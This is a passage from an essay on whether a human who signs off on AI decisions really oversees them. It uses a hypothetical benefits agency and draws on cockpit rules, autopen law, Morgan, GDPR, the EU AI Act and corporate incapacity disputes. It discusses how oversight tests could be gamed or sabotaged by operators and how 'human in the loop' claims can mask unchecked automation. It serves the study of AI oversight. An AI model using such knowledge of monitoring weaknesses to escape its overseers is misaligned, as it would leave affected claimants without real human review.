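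Junior pilots also need protection. *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) quotes an American Airlines rule that made first officers responsible for warning the captain, however often the captain ignored them. The captain could disregard the advice but could not order them to stop giving it. In a survey of 6,300 European pilots, Rutten and colleagues found that respondents had asked colleagues an average of 43 times in their careers whether they were too tired to fly, though some answered 999, which raises the average. Pilots ask about each other's fitness so often that the question is no longer an accusation, as it was when Lansing put it to Wilson's cabinet.

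Automatic checks have done less well at telling activity from attention. Many trains have a "dead man's switch" that the driver must keep operating to show alertness. Rutten and colleagues report that an incapacitated driver can leave such a switch activated, as happened before a 2003 crash at Waterfall in Australia, and that alert drivers may operate it out of habit. A system that monitored pilots' use of the controls, tested on 28 flights, could not reliably detect fatigue from those inputs alone. Similarly, clicking "approve" 3,000 times a day does not show that a director is paying attention to the decisions.

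### A rule for people who oversee AI

Published proposals already cover parts of a similar rule for AI overseers. Boudreaux has proposed indicators to track, Gaube and colleagues have described the abilities an overseer needs, and Raskin's bill provides a model for an independent examining body. None of them includes suspending an overseer's power to sign when the measurements are bad. That step and the thresholds, panel and defaults suggested below are inferred from constitutional and cockpit rules, and nobody has tested them together.

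The rule needs a trigger for each ability that a functionally incapacitated overseer may lack. The triggers should apply to one class of decisions at a time.

| Ability | Trigger | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The director gives no adequate answer to two unannounced questions about why the rules led to particular refusals | Leave, illness or unclear questions |
| Question | She catches fewer than 10 of 30 seeded errors | Planted errors that do not resemble real ones |
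| Change | Two instructions in a row leave the letters as they were | A legal or budget limit |

A director who normally catches 60 per cent of errors would catch fewer than ten out of 30 only about once in a thousand tests, while one who normally catches 10 per cent would almost always do so. But a director who normally catches a third would fail a little over four times in ten, largely by chance. A trigger should therefore open an inquiry, much as the pilots' rule creates a suspicion, and people who can look at the whole case should decide whether the director is incapable.

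Those people could be a small panel of named office-holders, as in the Regency Act. For the benefits agency, they might be the national auditor, a senior judge from the benefits tribunal and the head of another agency, and any two could make a declaration. They should gather evidence without relying on the system or its operators, and none of them should take over the director's powers. Caseworkers, auditors and claimants' groups should be able to report a trigger. A caseworker who does so needs the kind of protection American Airlines gave its first officers.

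Constitutions usually transfer power to a deputy, but the director's deputy would be in no better position than she is. After a declaration, the agency could pause the affected decisions, slow them down, or pass them to people with enough time to read the files. The choice should depend on which delays do the most harm. The agency could continue payments and issue clear approvals while holding refusals in the affected class for caseworkers.

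Suppose 100 of the 3,000 daily letters refuse claims for chronic pain. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 33 hours a day, which is work for five caseworkers. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 1,000 hours a day and more than 140 people. An agency that has kept some experienced caseworkers could therefore do the reviews that a narrow declaration requires, but probably not those that a general one requires.

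Aviation may soon face a similar problem. Manufacturers have approached Europe's aviation regulator about letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. *eMCO Medical Considerations* (2025) points out that the thousandfold reduction in risk depends on having two pilots in the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues warn that a resting pilot might take several minutes to arrive, and would then have to wake up fully and work out what was happening. Caseworkers who left the agency two years earlier would take far longer to resume their jobs.

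Some small aircraft can land themselves if the pilot stops touching the controls. This is a good default because everyone on board wants to land safely. At the benefits agency, the same default would give the AI system more authority just when its overseer had lost hers.

The director could return to the affected class by passing a fresh test, preferably with fewer cases and better evidence than before. The panel should have to answer a challenge within a fixed time, such as 21 days. Under Section 4 the president wins if Congress misses its deadline, but restoring the director by default would also restore the system's unchecked refusals. It would be safer to leave those claims with the caseworkers and send an overdue case to the legislature, so that a temporary arrangement does not become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. (Whether her earlier signatures remain valid is a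 separate legal question.)

A voluntary procedure would probably be used more often. The aviation manual quotes an airline captain who developed severe stomach pains between Las Vegas and Los Angeles, gave command to the first officer, and lay on the cockpit floor until they landed. The director should also be able to say that she cannot properly review medical claims this month, and hand them over without losing her job. The manual warns that applicants may withhold medical information if they think the standards are unjust. Rutten and colleagues say medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots fear losing their licences. A director who expected to be dismissed would have the same reason to hide a problem.

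### False alarms and abuse

Suppose 50 of 1,000 offices have a functionally incapacitated overseer. A test flags 80 per cent of those overseers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the capable ones.

| Rule | Incapacitated overseers flagged | Capable overseers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 40 | about 48 |
| Two failed tests in a row | 32 | about 2 |

With a single test, more than half of the people flagged would be capable. Requiring two failures nearly eliminates these false alarms but misses eight more incapable overseers. It also delays action, so wrong refusals keep going out until the second test. The second test adds little if both tests are held in a month when half the staff are ill. An agency could reduce the harm from waiting by having caseworkers check a sample of refusals after the first failure, and suspending the director's sign-off only after the second.

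False alarms would also lead people to ignore the rule. If the panel interrupted the agency every few months and found nothing wrong, ministers would soon demand higher thresholds and might set them so high that no director could fail.

Operators could abuse the rule by helping an inattentive director pass the tests when they benefit from her inattention, or by making a vigilant director fail when she is causing them trouble. They could cause a failure by, for example, overloading her with cases, muddling the summaries or delaying her instructions. Their logs would accurately record the resulting triggers. The panel therefore has to ask what caused a failure as well as whether it happened, and should closely examine any change made to the system shortly before the test.

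The best protection is to make sure that operators gain nothing when the director fails. If a declaration also takes the affected decisions away from the AI system, operators who sabotage her will lose the authority they were trying to extend. This does not deter everyone, since a rival supplier might welcome the disruption and a finance ministry might welcome delayed payments. Continuing payments and postponing only refusals removes the ministry's motive, but it gives dishonest claimants a reason to hope for a long inquiry.

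## What the law asks of a signature

If a panel suspends the benefits director's power to sign medical refusals, the thousands of refusals she has already signed remain in force. A claimant who wants to overturn one has to explain what was wrong with it even though the right person signed it freely and in the proper place. In some branches of law, courts would treat her signature as nearly conclusive, while in others they would consider what she knew, whom she obeyed, or whether she did anything except sign.

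### Borrowing a hand

The US Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to sign it. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for the White House, concludes that the president may tell a subordinate to affix the signature. The subordinate may use an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature in ink, but the president must personally decide to approve the bill. In 1855, an attorney general compared that decision to a senator's vote, which nobody else can cast.

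The opinion draws on several earlier rulings about officials who were too ill or too busy to write. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt allowed a Secretary of the Treasury who could no longer sign his name to use a stamp. The Secretary had to keep the stamp himself, and either apply it or have someone apply it in his presence. Wirt assumed that the Secretary could see well enough to stop anyone from swapping one paper for another. Later attorneys general dropped the requirement of presence, but one wrote in 1917 that the signature must still be the official's "conscious and deliberate act".

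Woodrow Wilson's illness raised the same problem. He could not sign the commissions of many diplomats and consuls, and his Secretary of State asked whether he could sign them in Wilson's name. A Justice Department official replied, hesitantly and informally, that this would seem to be enough if each commission declared that it was the President's act, signed at his direction. Wilson had apparently chosen these people before he fell ill, so only the paperwork was missing. The advice would have been much less useful for a new appointment, because the Secretary could not have checked what the President had directed.

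In 1926 the department advised that the record should show that the President himself had chosen each person appointed. In 1954 it suggested that he could show this for many people at once by signing one memorandum that listed them by name, after which a machine could sign all their commissions. The benefits director also approves a batch of documents with one act, but she first sees most of the decisions in it when it arrives, whereas the President had already chosen everyone on his list.

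Not everyone accepts the 2005 opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?* discussed it when President Barack Obama, while abroad, planned to have his signature affixed to a bill in Washington. Blackman's *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen* (2011) pointed to an article arguing that signing a bill this way outside the president's presence is unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel had considered that objection and reasoned that presence mattered in the old cases because it gave people control over what others did in their names, and that a specific instruction gives them the same control. That reasoning is sensible as long as somebody can later prove that the president gave the instruction.

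### The one who decides must hear

Even a personal, deliberate approval may not be enough if the law requires the office-holder to consider the evidence. In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. He stated in the order that he had carefully considered the entire record. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and knew only what his staff had told him. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), that "the one who decides must hear", and that if the allegation was true, the agents had not received the "full hearing" the statute required.

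Hughes allowed staff to take testimony, sift it and analyse it, but the person making the decision had to weigh the evidence that justified it. In this case an acting secretary heard the oral argument, but the Secretary, who had not heard it, took responsibility for the order. If the same official had done both, the Court would have faced only a question of delegation. The benefits agency has the same split, because AI agents read the files and the director answers for the result.

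*Morgan* does not cover every signature. The Court stressed that setting rates after a hearing resembles judging and distinguished it from ordinary executive work, so the case might do little for a claimant whose statute provides for no hearing. Hughes also made a more widely useful point, that an official's own account of the procedure is not conclusive, because officials could otherwise satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The statement "I have reviewed your claim" in the benefits agency's form letter is an assertion of this kind.

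The agents won again in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), which held the order void because they had not had a full hearing. The Secretary then reopened the case, took new evidence and set the same rates for the disputed years. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a majority of the Court upheld the new order, finding that the Secretary had considered what had changed since 1933. Justice Owen Roberts dissented, objecting that the findings on costs matched the old ones to the fourth decimal place, with one immaterial exception. The litigation grew out of an inquiry begun in 1930, and more than half a million dollars in fees depended on it.

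The 1941 judgment also made it much harder to find out whether an official had heard the case he decided. The trial court had let the agents question the Secretary about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. His answers did him no harm. They showed that he had handled the record much as a judge would, and that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials sided with the agents. The Supreme Court still ruled that he should never have been questioned, just as a judge does not have to testify about how he reached a verdict.

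In 1971 the Court allowed such questioning only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A claimant therefore needs good evidence of a facade before a court will help look for one. Without this requirement, every claimant could question the director about every letter, and she would have little time left for her job.

American courts also start from the presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth about its process, records and reasons. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reports that many federal judges no longer extend it to the Trump administration because of the administration's misconduct. Just Security's survey of this distrust included 90 cases by March 2026. But these judges stopped trusting officials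 who had misstated facts to them. The benefits director believes that she reviews the letters, so she would not give a judge that reason to doubt her.

### The autopen dispute

In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a staff report on President Joe Biden's use of the autopen, based on 14 interviews and depositions. The Republicans accused Biden's inner circle of hiding his mental and physical decline by restricting access to him and scripting his appearances. They also said there were serious gaps in the records of his decisions, and that staff had carried out some executive actions without a written authorisation or a clear record that Biden had approved them. They singled out pardons from his last days in office. They concluded that aides had used presidential power without his direct authorisation.

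Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, found no concrete evidence in the Republican report that aides had conspired to act without Biden's knowledge, or that he was unaware of what was issued in his name. Biden called such claims "ridiculous and false", and the committee's Democrats called the inquiry a distraction. His doctor and two aides refused to testify, invoking their right not to incriminate themselves. The Republican majority took this as an attempt to hide their part in a cover-up, but innocent witnesses can invoke the right too, so the refusals don't settle whether they took part in one.

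Reports conflict on whether the criminal inquiry into autopen use has ended. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* reported in 2026 that federal prosecutors in Washington had dropped it because, according to a source, they never found a "legal hook". Rabinowitz and Reid, in *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says*, quoted a senior Justice Department official who said prosecutors were still examining whether aides had used the autopen beyond what Biden authorised. Biden was not under investigation, and the official did not think a president was barred from using an autopen for pardons. Even if prosecutors did drop the case, that would not establish who made the decisions, since prosecutors also need a crime to charge.

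The committee's majority wanted to treat every autopen action as void unless evidence shows that Biden took it. The 1926 advice gives this some support, because it too wanted the record to show that the choice was the President's. But the advice was about how to issue commissions properly, and the majority's rule would cancel decisions that a president really made and a clerk failed to file. (The Constitution requires a signature on bills. It does not mention one for pardons.)

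Poor records make either burden of proof work badly. Suppose a machine signs 100 documents for an official who decided 90 of them, but written approvals survive for only 60.

| Rule | Documents that stand | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Void unless someone proves approval | 60 | 30 genuine decisions lost |
| Valid unless someone disproves approval | 100, if nobody can disprove any | 10 unauthorised documents survive |

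If the office had filed all 90 approvals, the first rule would make no mistakes. The second rule would also work better, because a missing approval in an otherwise complete file would be suspicious. The gaps that the committee found in Biden's records do not prove that his aides governed, but they make it harder for him to prove that he did, which is a reason to keep better records.

### Looking behind a board

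Company law does more to identify the person giving the orders. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a person is a shadow director if the directors are "accustomed to act" in accordance with that person's directions or instructions. Shadow directors owe the company the general duties of a director as far as those duties can apply to them, and courts can disqualify them from running companies. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that someone can be a shadow director even if the directors keep some discretion and that person doesn't control everything the company does, since the aim was to identify people with real influence.

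Because the test depends on habit, it requires evidence from a series of decisions. A single case of a board doing what an outsider wanted would prove little. A record of the directors' own first views, kept alongside the outsider's instructions, would help a court see the habit.

An AI system cannot be a shadow director, because the Act defines a shadow director as a person and software is not a person in law. The company that supplies the system or an engineer who writes its instructions could be one. A supplier would probably argue that the Act exempts people whose professional advice the directors follow. That defence is stronger for a supplier that answers questions about a published model than for one that rewrites the settings each month to get the outcomes it wants. If nobody steers the system, there is no shadow director, even if the board always obeys it.

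The Companies Act test also does not apply to a government agency, where the person giving orders may have a right to give them. Rozenshtein (*The Unitary Artificial Executive*, 2025) expects AI to let an American president apply their preferences directly to decisions across the executive branch, and thinks this would fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. An official could then sign decisions that the White House had determined through a model's settings, and a court might regard this as simply a president supervising subordinates.

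Tax courts have a different reason to ask who runs a board. A company incorporated abroad can still be taxed as a British resident if its central management and control is in Britain, so some owners appoint foreign directors and keep making the decisions at home. In *Wood v Holden* (2006), a British couple's advisers had set up a tax plan involving a Dutch company, whose managing director was a trust company in Amsterdam. The tax authority argued that the Dutch managers had merely signed what the advisers prepared, and lost. The Court of Appeal distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates, and found no evidence that anyone had dictated. In the High Court, Mr Justice Park had accepted that the answer could be different if directors signed "mindlessly", without thinking about what the documents were.

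In *Bywater Investments v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), the High Court of Australia held that several companies with directors abroad were resident in Australia because Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, made their decisions and the directors carried them out. The judges contrasted this with an older case in which directors usually followed their accountants' advice but would have refused to do anything they considered improper.

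An investigator can test a board's willingness to refuse by planting errors in the documents it is asked to sign. A director who sends back 25 of 30 planted errors is still applying her mind, even if she approves everything else, while one who signs all 30 looks more like Gould's directors. *Wood v Holden* sets a low standard, though. The court accepted little thought as enough for tax purposes, but it did not decide whether that is enough for a person whose income depends on the result.

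### Decisions by machine

Data protection law addresses the human's role most directly. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which include decisions that a law authorises, come with safeguards. An institution might hope to avoid these rules by adding a person who clicks "approve".

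Two European judgments make that harder. In the first, a German woman who had been refused a loan asked Schufa, a credit-rating agency, about her score. Schufa argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that Schufa could otherwise escape the rule on automated decisions because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. By the same logic, an AI system's recommendation to refuse a benefit could count as the decision, even though a director signs afterwards.

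Uber cut off several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the employees' part had been much more than "purely symbolic", partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or were qualified to judge. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so Uber had to produce this evidence. A claimant relying on *Morgan*, by contrast, must struggle to find evidence of what the Secretary read.

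Britain has replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO applies this standard when a manager rejects job applicants after only a glance. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) lists the safeguards that Article 22C requires: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a right to contest the outcome. For most decisions these rules are looser than before, because an organisation may automate the decision if it provides the safeguards. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, including health data, so the benefits agency could not lawfully automate refusals of medical claims without the claimant's explicit consent or a suitable legal basis. If the director's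 involvement in those refusals is not meaningful, they may be unlawful.

The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Until it does, much depends on how a tribunal describes the process. According to Cornerstone Barristers' summary of *Hurfurt v ICO* (2026), a case about access to information from the Department for Work and Pensions, the public interest in disclosure was strong and the department's privacy notice was inadequate, but the decision was not fully automated.

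The safeguards can fail where a facade already exists, because a claimant who asks for human intervention may get the same director reading the same summary. Unless the agency gives the request to someone with time to read the file, it will comply with Article 22C in form but repeat the original fault.

### The duty to inquire

English public law offers a claimant another argument, whether or not the decision is classed as automated. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this to local councils, warning that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where an AI system's inputs came from or whether they were relevant. In the benefits agency's chronic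 pain cases, a claimant could argue that nobody with authority asked for the specialist's letter.

Courts usually let public bodies decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if the inquiry was so limited that it was irrational. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the duty to inquire is stricter for certain decisions to detain migrants. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* asks whether the duty could also help people challenge public bodies that fail to collect systemic information. If so, an agency that had never measured its system's error rate might have trouble claiming that it had informed itself.

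Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines the Home Office's use of AI-generated case summaries in asylum decisions under public law, data protection law, equality law and the European Convention on Human Rights. A caseworker who reads only a summary has made some inquiry, but whether that inquiry was reasonable depends on what the summary left out and whether the caseworker had any reason to look further.

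Cornerstone Barristers name unlawful delegation and "fettering of discretion" as further grounds of challenge. Fettering means applying a policy so rigidly that nobody considers an exception. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, English courts have accepted that civil servants may make decisions in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for those decisions. The law is unsettled on whether software can take the civil servant's place. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has chosen public sector automated decision-making as one of its next projects.

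### A working override button

The EU's AI Act is meant to ensure that a human can intervene before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk.

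The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as benefits, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. CMS's *AI Watch* reports that some of the Act's rules also took effect in the United Kingdom, in Northern Ireland, on 10 November 2026.

Article 14 mainly concerns what the overseer can do. A supplier could give the benefits director a clear screen, accurate warnings and a working override button, and she could still approve 3,000 letters a day without reading them. Article 26 partly closes this gap, because it is hard to argue that someone with less than ten seconds per letter has the support she needs. Even so, the Act might catch a badly designed system more reliably than a well-designed one whose output nobody questions.

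### What each rule would take as proof

| Rule | What a court would ask | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US law on signatures | Did the office-holder approve this document? | A dated instruction that identifies it |
| *Morgan* | Did the person who decided consider the evidence? | The official record, or a strong showing of misconduct that justifies questioning |
| Shadow director | Whose instructions do the directors habitually follow? | A series of instructions and the decisions that followed |
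| Tax residence | Did the board decide, or did an outsider dictate? | Proposals the board refused, or would have refused |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Was the human's part meaningful? | The reviewer's time, knowledge and power to change the result |
| *Tameside* | Did the decision-maker take reasonable steps to find out? | Requests for information made before the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Could a competent person oversee the system? | Design documents, staffing and tests of the override |

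The director would easily satisfy the American law on signatures, because she approves each batch herself. She would have most trouble with data protection law, under which her actual contribution matters and the agency must account for it. The test in *Morgan* is almost the same, but the case also protects her from having to show that she meets it.

None of these rules was designed to detect a facade, and most of them judge one decision at a time, whereas the tests that reveal a facade usually produce percentages. Suppose an audit shows that the director opened the file in 10 of 100 medical refusals, but not which ten. Each claimant can argue that there is a 90 per cent chance she never opened theirs, and a civil court normally requires only more than 50 per cent. But if all 100 claimants argue this, they all win, including the ten whose files she opened. Lawyers have long disagreed about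 whether a percentage alone can prove an individual case. A claimant would have a much stronger case with a record showing that the director approved that claimant's refusal letter after five seconds without opening the file.

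## Why concealment lasts and what disclosure can reveal

A record of a five-second approval helps a claimant only if someone hands it over. The people who could hand it over work for the agency or its supplier, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet. Staff often depend on the office-holder for their jobs, and a doctor owes loyalty to a patient. Rivals who want to speak usually lack proof. Even people with proof may stay silent if nobody knows who would take over.

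### Mitterrand's doctor

François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981 and promised to publish a health bulletin every six months. That November his doctors found he had cancer. The public did not officially learn of it until 1992, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004). His private physician, Claude Gubler, signed incomplete bulletins in the meantime and later wrote that Mitterrand had ordered the secrecy. A private laboratory ran Mitterrand's tests under a false name.

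Mitterrand's promise of openness made the deception more effective. Voters would have wondered about his health if he had published nothing, but he gave them regular reports signed by a doctor. Like Grayson's bulletins on Wilson, these reports came from a doctor the patient could dismiss, and Mitterrand dismissed Gubler in 1994.

After years of signing misleading bulletins about Mitterrand's health, Gubler told the truth in *Le Grand Secret*, which came out on 17 January 1996, nine days after Mitterrand died. The book sold about 40,000 copies before a judge halted distribution the next day. A criminal court then gave Gubler a four-month suspended sentence for breaching professional confidence. He argued in a civil case that he was correcting the record, but the court replied that confidentiality did not allow doctors to become "guarantors of the proper functioning of State institutions".

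The European Court of Human Rights accepted the temporary ban on the book but found that the permanent one violated freedom of expression. By October 1996 the information was widely known, and the public's interest in the history of Mitterrand's presidency had come to outweigh his family's claim to secrecy. But the Court did not release doctors from their duty of confidentiality, so its ruling helps historians more than voters, who need the information while the president is still in office.

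Mitterrand's cancer is not evidence that anyone else governed for him. Sahuc (2004) reports in *L'homme du jour Claude Gubler* that Gubler, Mitterrand's doctor, claimed the President could no longer do his job by late 1994. But Mitterrand had dismissed Gubler that year, so Gubler had a grievance and perhaps little recent knowledge. By then the public knew the diagnosis but had no independent account of whether Mitterrand was still doing his job.

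### Redstone's two boards

Sumner Redstone controlled about 80 per cent of the voting shares in the media companies Viacom and CBS, and was executive chairman of both. His health collapsed in 2014, the year he turned 91. The fullest account of what the CBS board saw is in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Feuer v. Redstone* (2018), which mostly relies on a shareholder's allegations. The court assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether the lawsuit could proceed.

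Redstone joined three board meetings by telephone in the second half of 2014, and at each he said only "Hello Everyone". In 2015 he greeted one meeting and was silent at the rest. CBS paid him $10.75 million for 2014. The minutes from this period contain no discussion of his capacity, and the Delaware Court of Chancery found no memorandum weighing what he could still do. The directors' lawyers said the law does not require detailed minutes. The court agreed, but let the claims about his salary go ahead. Like the people accused in the autopen dispute, the directors had few records with which to answer the accusation.

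Some of the people who knew Redstone best changed their accounts when their own positions changed. Philippe Dauman, Viacom's chief executive, had "a constituency of one", according to *Here's What's Really Going on Inside the Fractious Battle for Viacom* (Elkind and Jones, 2016), and received $54 million in 2015. Late that year Manuela Herzer, a former companion of Redstone's, claimed in court that he had lacked the capacity to remove her as his medical decision-maker. Dauman swore that Redstone was "engaged, attentive, and opinionated as ever".

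In May 2016 Redstone removed Dauman from the trust that would control his shares if he died or became incapacitated. Dauman then sued, alleging that Redstone could not "participate in meaningful conversation". He said he had earlier meant only to help Redstone, a friend, keep his choice of health-care agent, and that Redstone had since declined rapidly. Herzer's timing was similar. She maintained that Redstone had been of sound mind until about the time he threw her out, a period in which he had raised her planned inheritance to $70 million. Both may have been sincere, but their doubts would have been more convincing if raised while they still benefited from his favour.

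Redstone's daughter Shari, the vice chair of both companies, had better information than most directors. From September 2014, one of his nurses secretly emailed her daily reports describing him as confused. She promised the nurse, "I will never tell anyone anything". Elkind and Jones found no sign that the reports reached either board. The Los Angeles Times' *Viacom's Philippe Dauman sues to get back on Sumner Redstone trust* (2016) reports that when Dauman later accused her of controlling her father, her spokeswoman called this "absurd" and said that he had his own independent advisers.

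Redstone's mental capacity was hard to prove even with lawyers and doctors on every side. A judge dismissed Herzer's case after one day of testimony, which included an 18-minute video of Redstone. Richwine (2016), in *Redstone competence trial ends as judge tosses lawsuit*, noted that the ruling did not address his ability to handle business. Redstone's spokesman said a psychiatrist had found only mild impairment (Reuters, 2016). Dauman's side replied that the psychiatrist was a paid consultant who had not considered complex decisions about public companies (*Sumner Redstone says Philippe Dauman has 'done a bad job running Viacom'*, Los Angeles Times, 2016). Herzer had also hired an expert, who diagnosed dementia.

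A lawyer for Redstone's granddaughter, who sided with Dauman, alleged that Shari Redstone got her father's signature by putting a pen in his hand and moving the paper under it, Courthouse News reported. In July a Massachusetts judge refused to order an immediate mental examination but ordered the release of medical records, according to TheWrap's *Massachusetts Judge Denies Motion for 'Immediate' Sumner Redstone Mental Exam*. By late August the two sides were close to a deal that would drop the claim of incapacity, as Crisco (2016) described in *Hearing Leads to Accord, Answers on Viacom Control & Sumner Redstone's Empire*. The settlement that followed ended the dispute between people who had seen Redstone up close, but it didn't tell other shareholders whether he was incapacitated. It later blocked a Viacom shareholder's lawsuit over his pay, Courthouse News reported.

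The succession rules also made it risky to be candid about Redstone's condition. The trust required either a court finding or the signatures of three doctors to declare him incapacitated, and the board of his family's holding company had to vote to begin the process. Dauman and Shari Redstone both sat on that board, and Redstone could remove its members. A finding of incapacity would have given his shares to seven trustees whose loyalties were uncertain and whom nobody could then dismiss. If either side had proved him incapacitated, the other might have gained control of both companies.

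The boards could have acted without a diagnosis. Redstone's contract with CBS required him to be "actively engaged" in setting strategy, guiding senior managers, coordinating the board and communicating with shareholders, and directors could have checked whether he was doing those things. In the Illinois News Bureau interview *When should a seriously ill CEO reveal their illness to shareholders?*, the business professor Ruth Aguilera argues that chief executives must disclose an illness that could affect their performance. But shareholders would often learn what they need to know from reports on the executive's work, which would intrude less on the executive's privacy.

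### "Merely alerts"

The imaginary benefits agency has similar people. An engineer at its supplier has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. The managers who bought the AI system have built their careers on its success. A rival supplier may suspect that nobody checks the letters but cannot see inside the agency. If someone proved that nobody checks them, the minister would have to find another way to decide 3,000 claims a day. The agency also has few human witnesses like Redstone's nurses, whose logs showed that he sometimes slept through board calls.

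An agency can also avoid scrutiny by pointing to the human who signs off on its decisions. US federal policy treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies that use high-impact AI must assess its effects, train staff, offer appeals and invite public feedback, although their chief AI officers can waive these requirements. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security declined to classify several tools as high-impact even though the policy presumed that they were. The department's reason was that its staff did not fully rely on the tools' output to make decisions or act.

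One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border, judges whether what it detects is a person, and notifies agents. The department says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

Both arguments have some force because they concern different decisions. An agent who responds to an alert can see whether the tower mistook a cow for a person, and then decides whether to arrest anyone. But the agent cannot respond to something the tower did not flag. The AI may therefore largely determine where agents are sent but have little influence on what they do there. The department's statement that humans make the decisions is not enough by itself. Figures on how often agents ignore alerts, or on how many stops began without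 one, could support it.

*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make federal agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation. An agency that repeals a rule generally has to give its reasons and answer significant public objections. If an AI system sorted the objections and drafted the answers, the official who signed them might not know why a particular objection was rejected.

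Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues. They trace "human in the loop" to control engineering, where a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. When a person approves a benefits decision, there is usually no such loop, because the outcome does not go back to the sources of the evidence. *Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the human is supposed to have and what evidence there is of that effect.

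They also see a legal incentive for humanwashing in Europe's rules on solely automated decisions. The *Schufa* judgment weakened that incentive, but a claimant still has to discover enough about the process to rely on the judgment.

Wilson and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks and where the AI was already better than the people. This is a good reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer automatically makes a strong system safer. It is a weaker argument against using AI at all, since people working with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people alone. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is.

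### Why a quiet record proves little

Niu compares public AI failures in ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. The data come from the AI Incident Database, which collects failures and controversies from public sources such as news reports, and a United Nations index of how far governments have moved their services online. The main test is whether a country was less likely to have any recorded incident in years after its index score rose. Comparing each country with itself controls for stable differences between countries in law or culture, and the model also allows for a steady trend over time.

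In the simplest model, the chance of a recorded incident is about ten percentage points lower when the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.1 higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model's result is significant at the 5 per cent level, but that model can use only six countries because the other four had incidents every year or never. Niu found no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per person, and takes this as a further sign that digital administrations keep some failures from becoming public.

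The data only weakly support this interpretation. The database also covers private systems, and better online services give a government no obvious way to hide a crash involving a company's self-driving car. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the annual comparison uses only four or five separate index values per country.

Niu also discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, both scandals in highly digitised countries. In both, harm accumulated for a long time before the public understood it. These cases show that an agency can cause serious harm that doesn't appear in its public record, but not how often this happens. Outsiders need evidence from inside a particular agency to find out whether it has happened there.

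### Logs and registers

The benefits agency could log each stage of a decision, and outsiders would learn more with each addition.

| The log contains | An outsider can work out |
|---|---|
| The final decision | How often the agency refuses each kind of claim |
| The system's recommendation as well | How often the director changes or rejects it |
| The director's view before she saw the recommendation | Who gives way when they disagree |
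| The time she spent and the files she opened | Whether she could have reviewed the evidence |
| Evidence the system found but left out | Whether it tends to omit the same kind of evidence |

The agency would record first views only for a random sample. The other entries need no extra work from the director.

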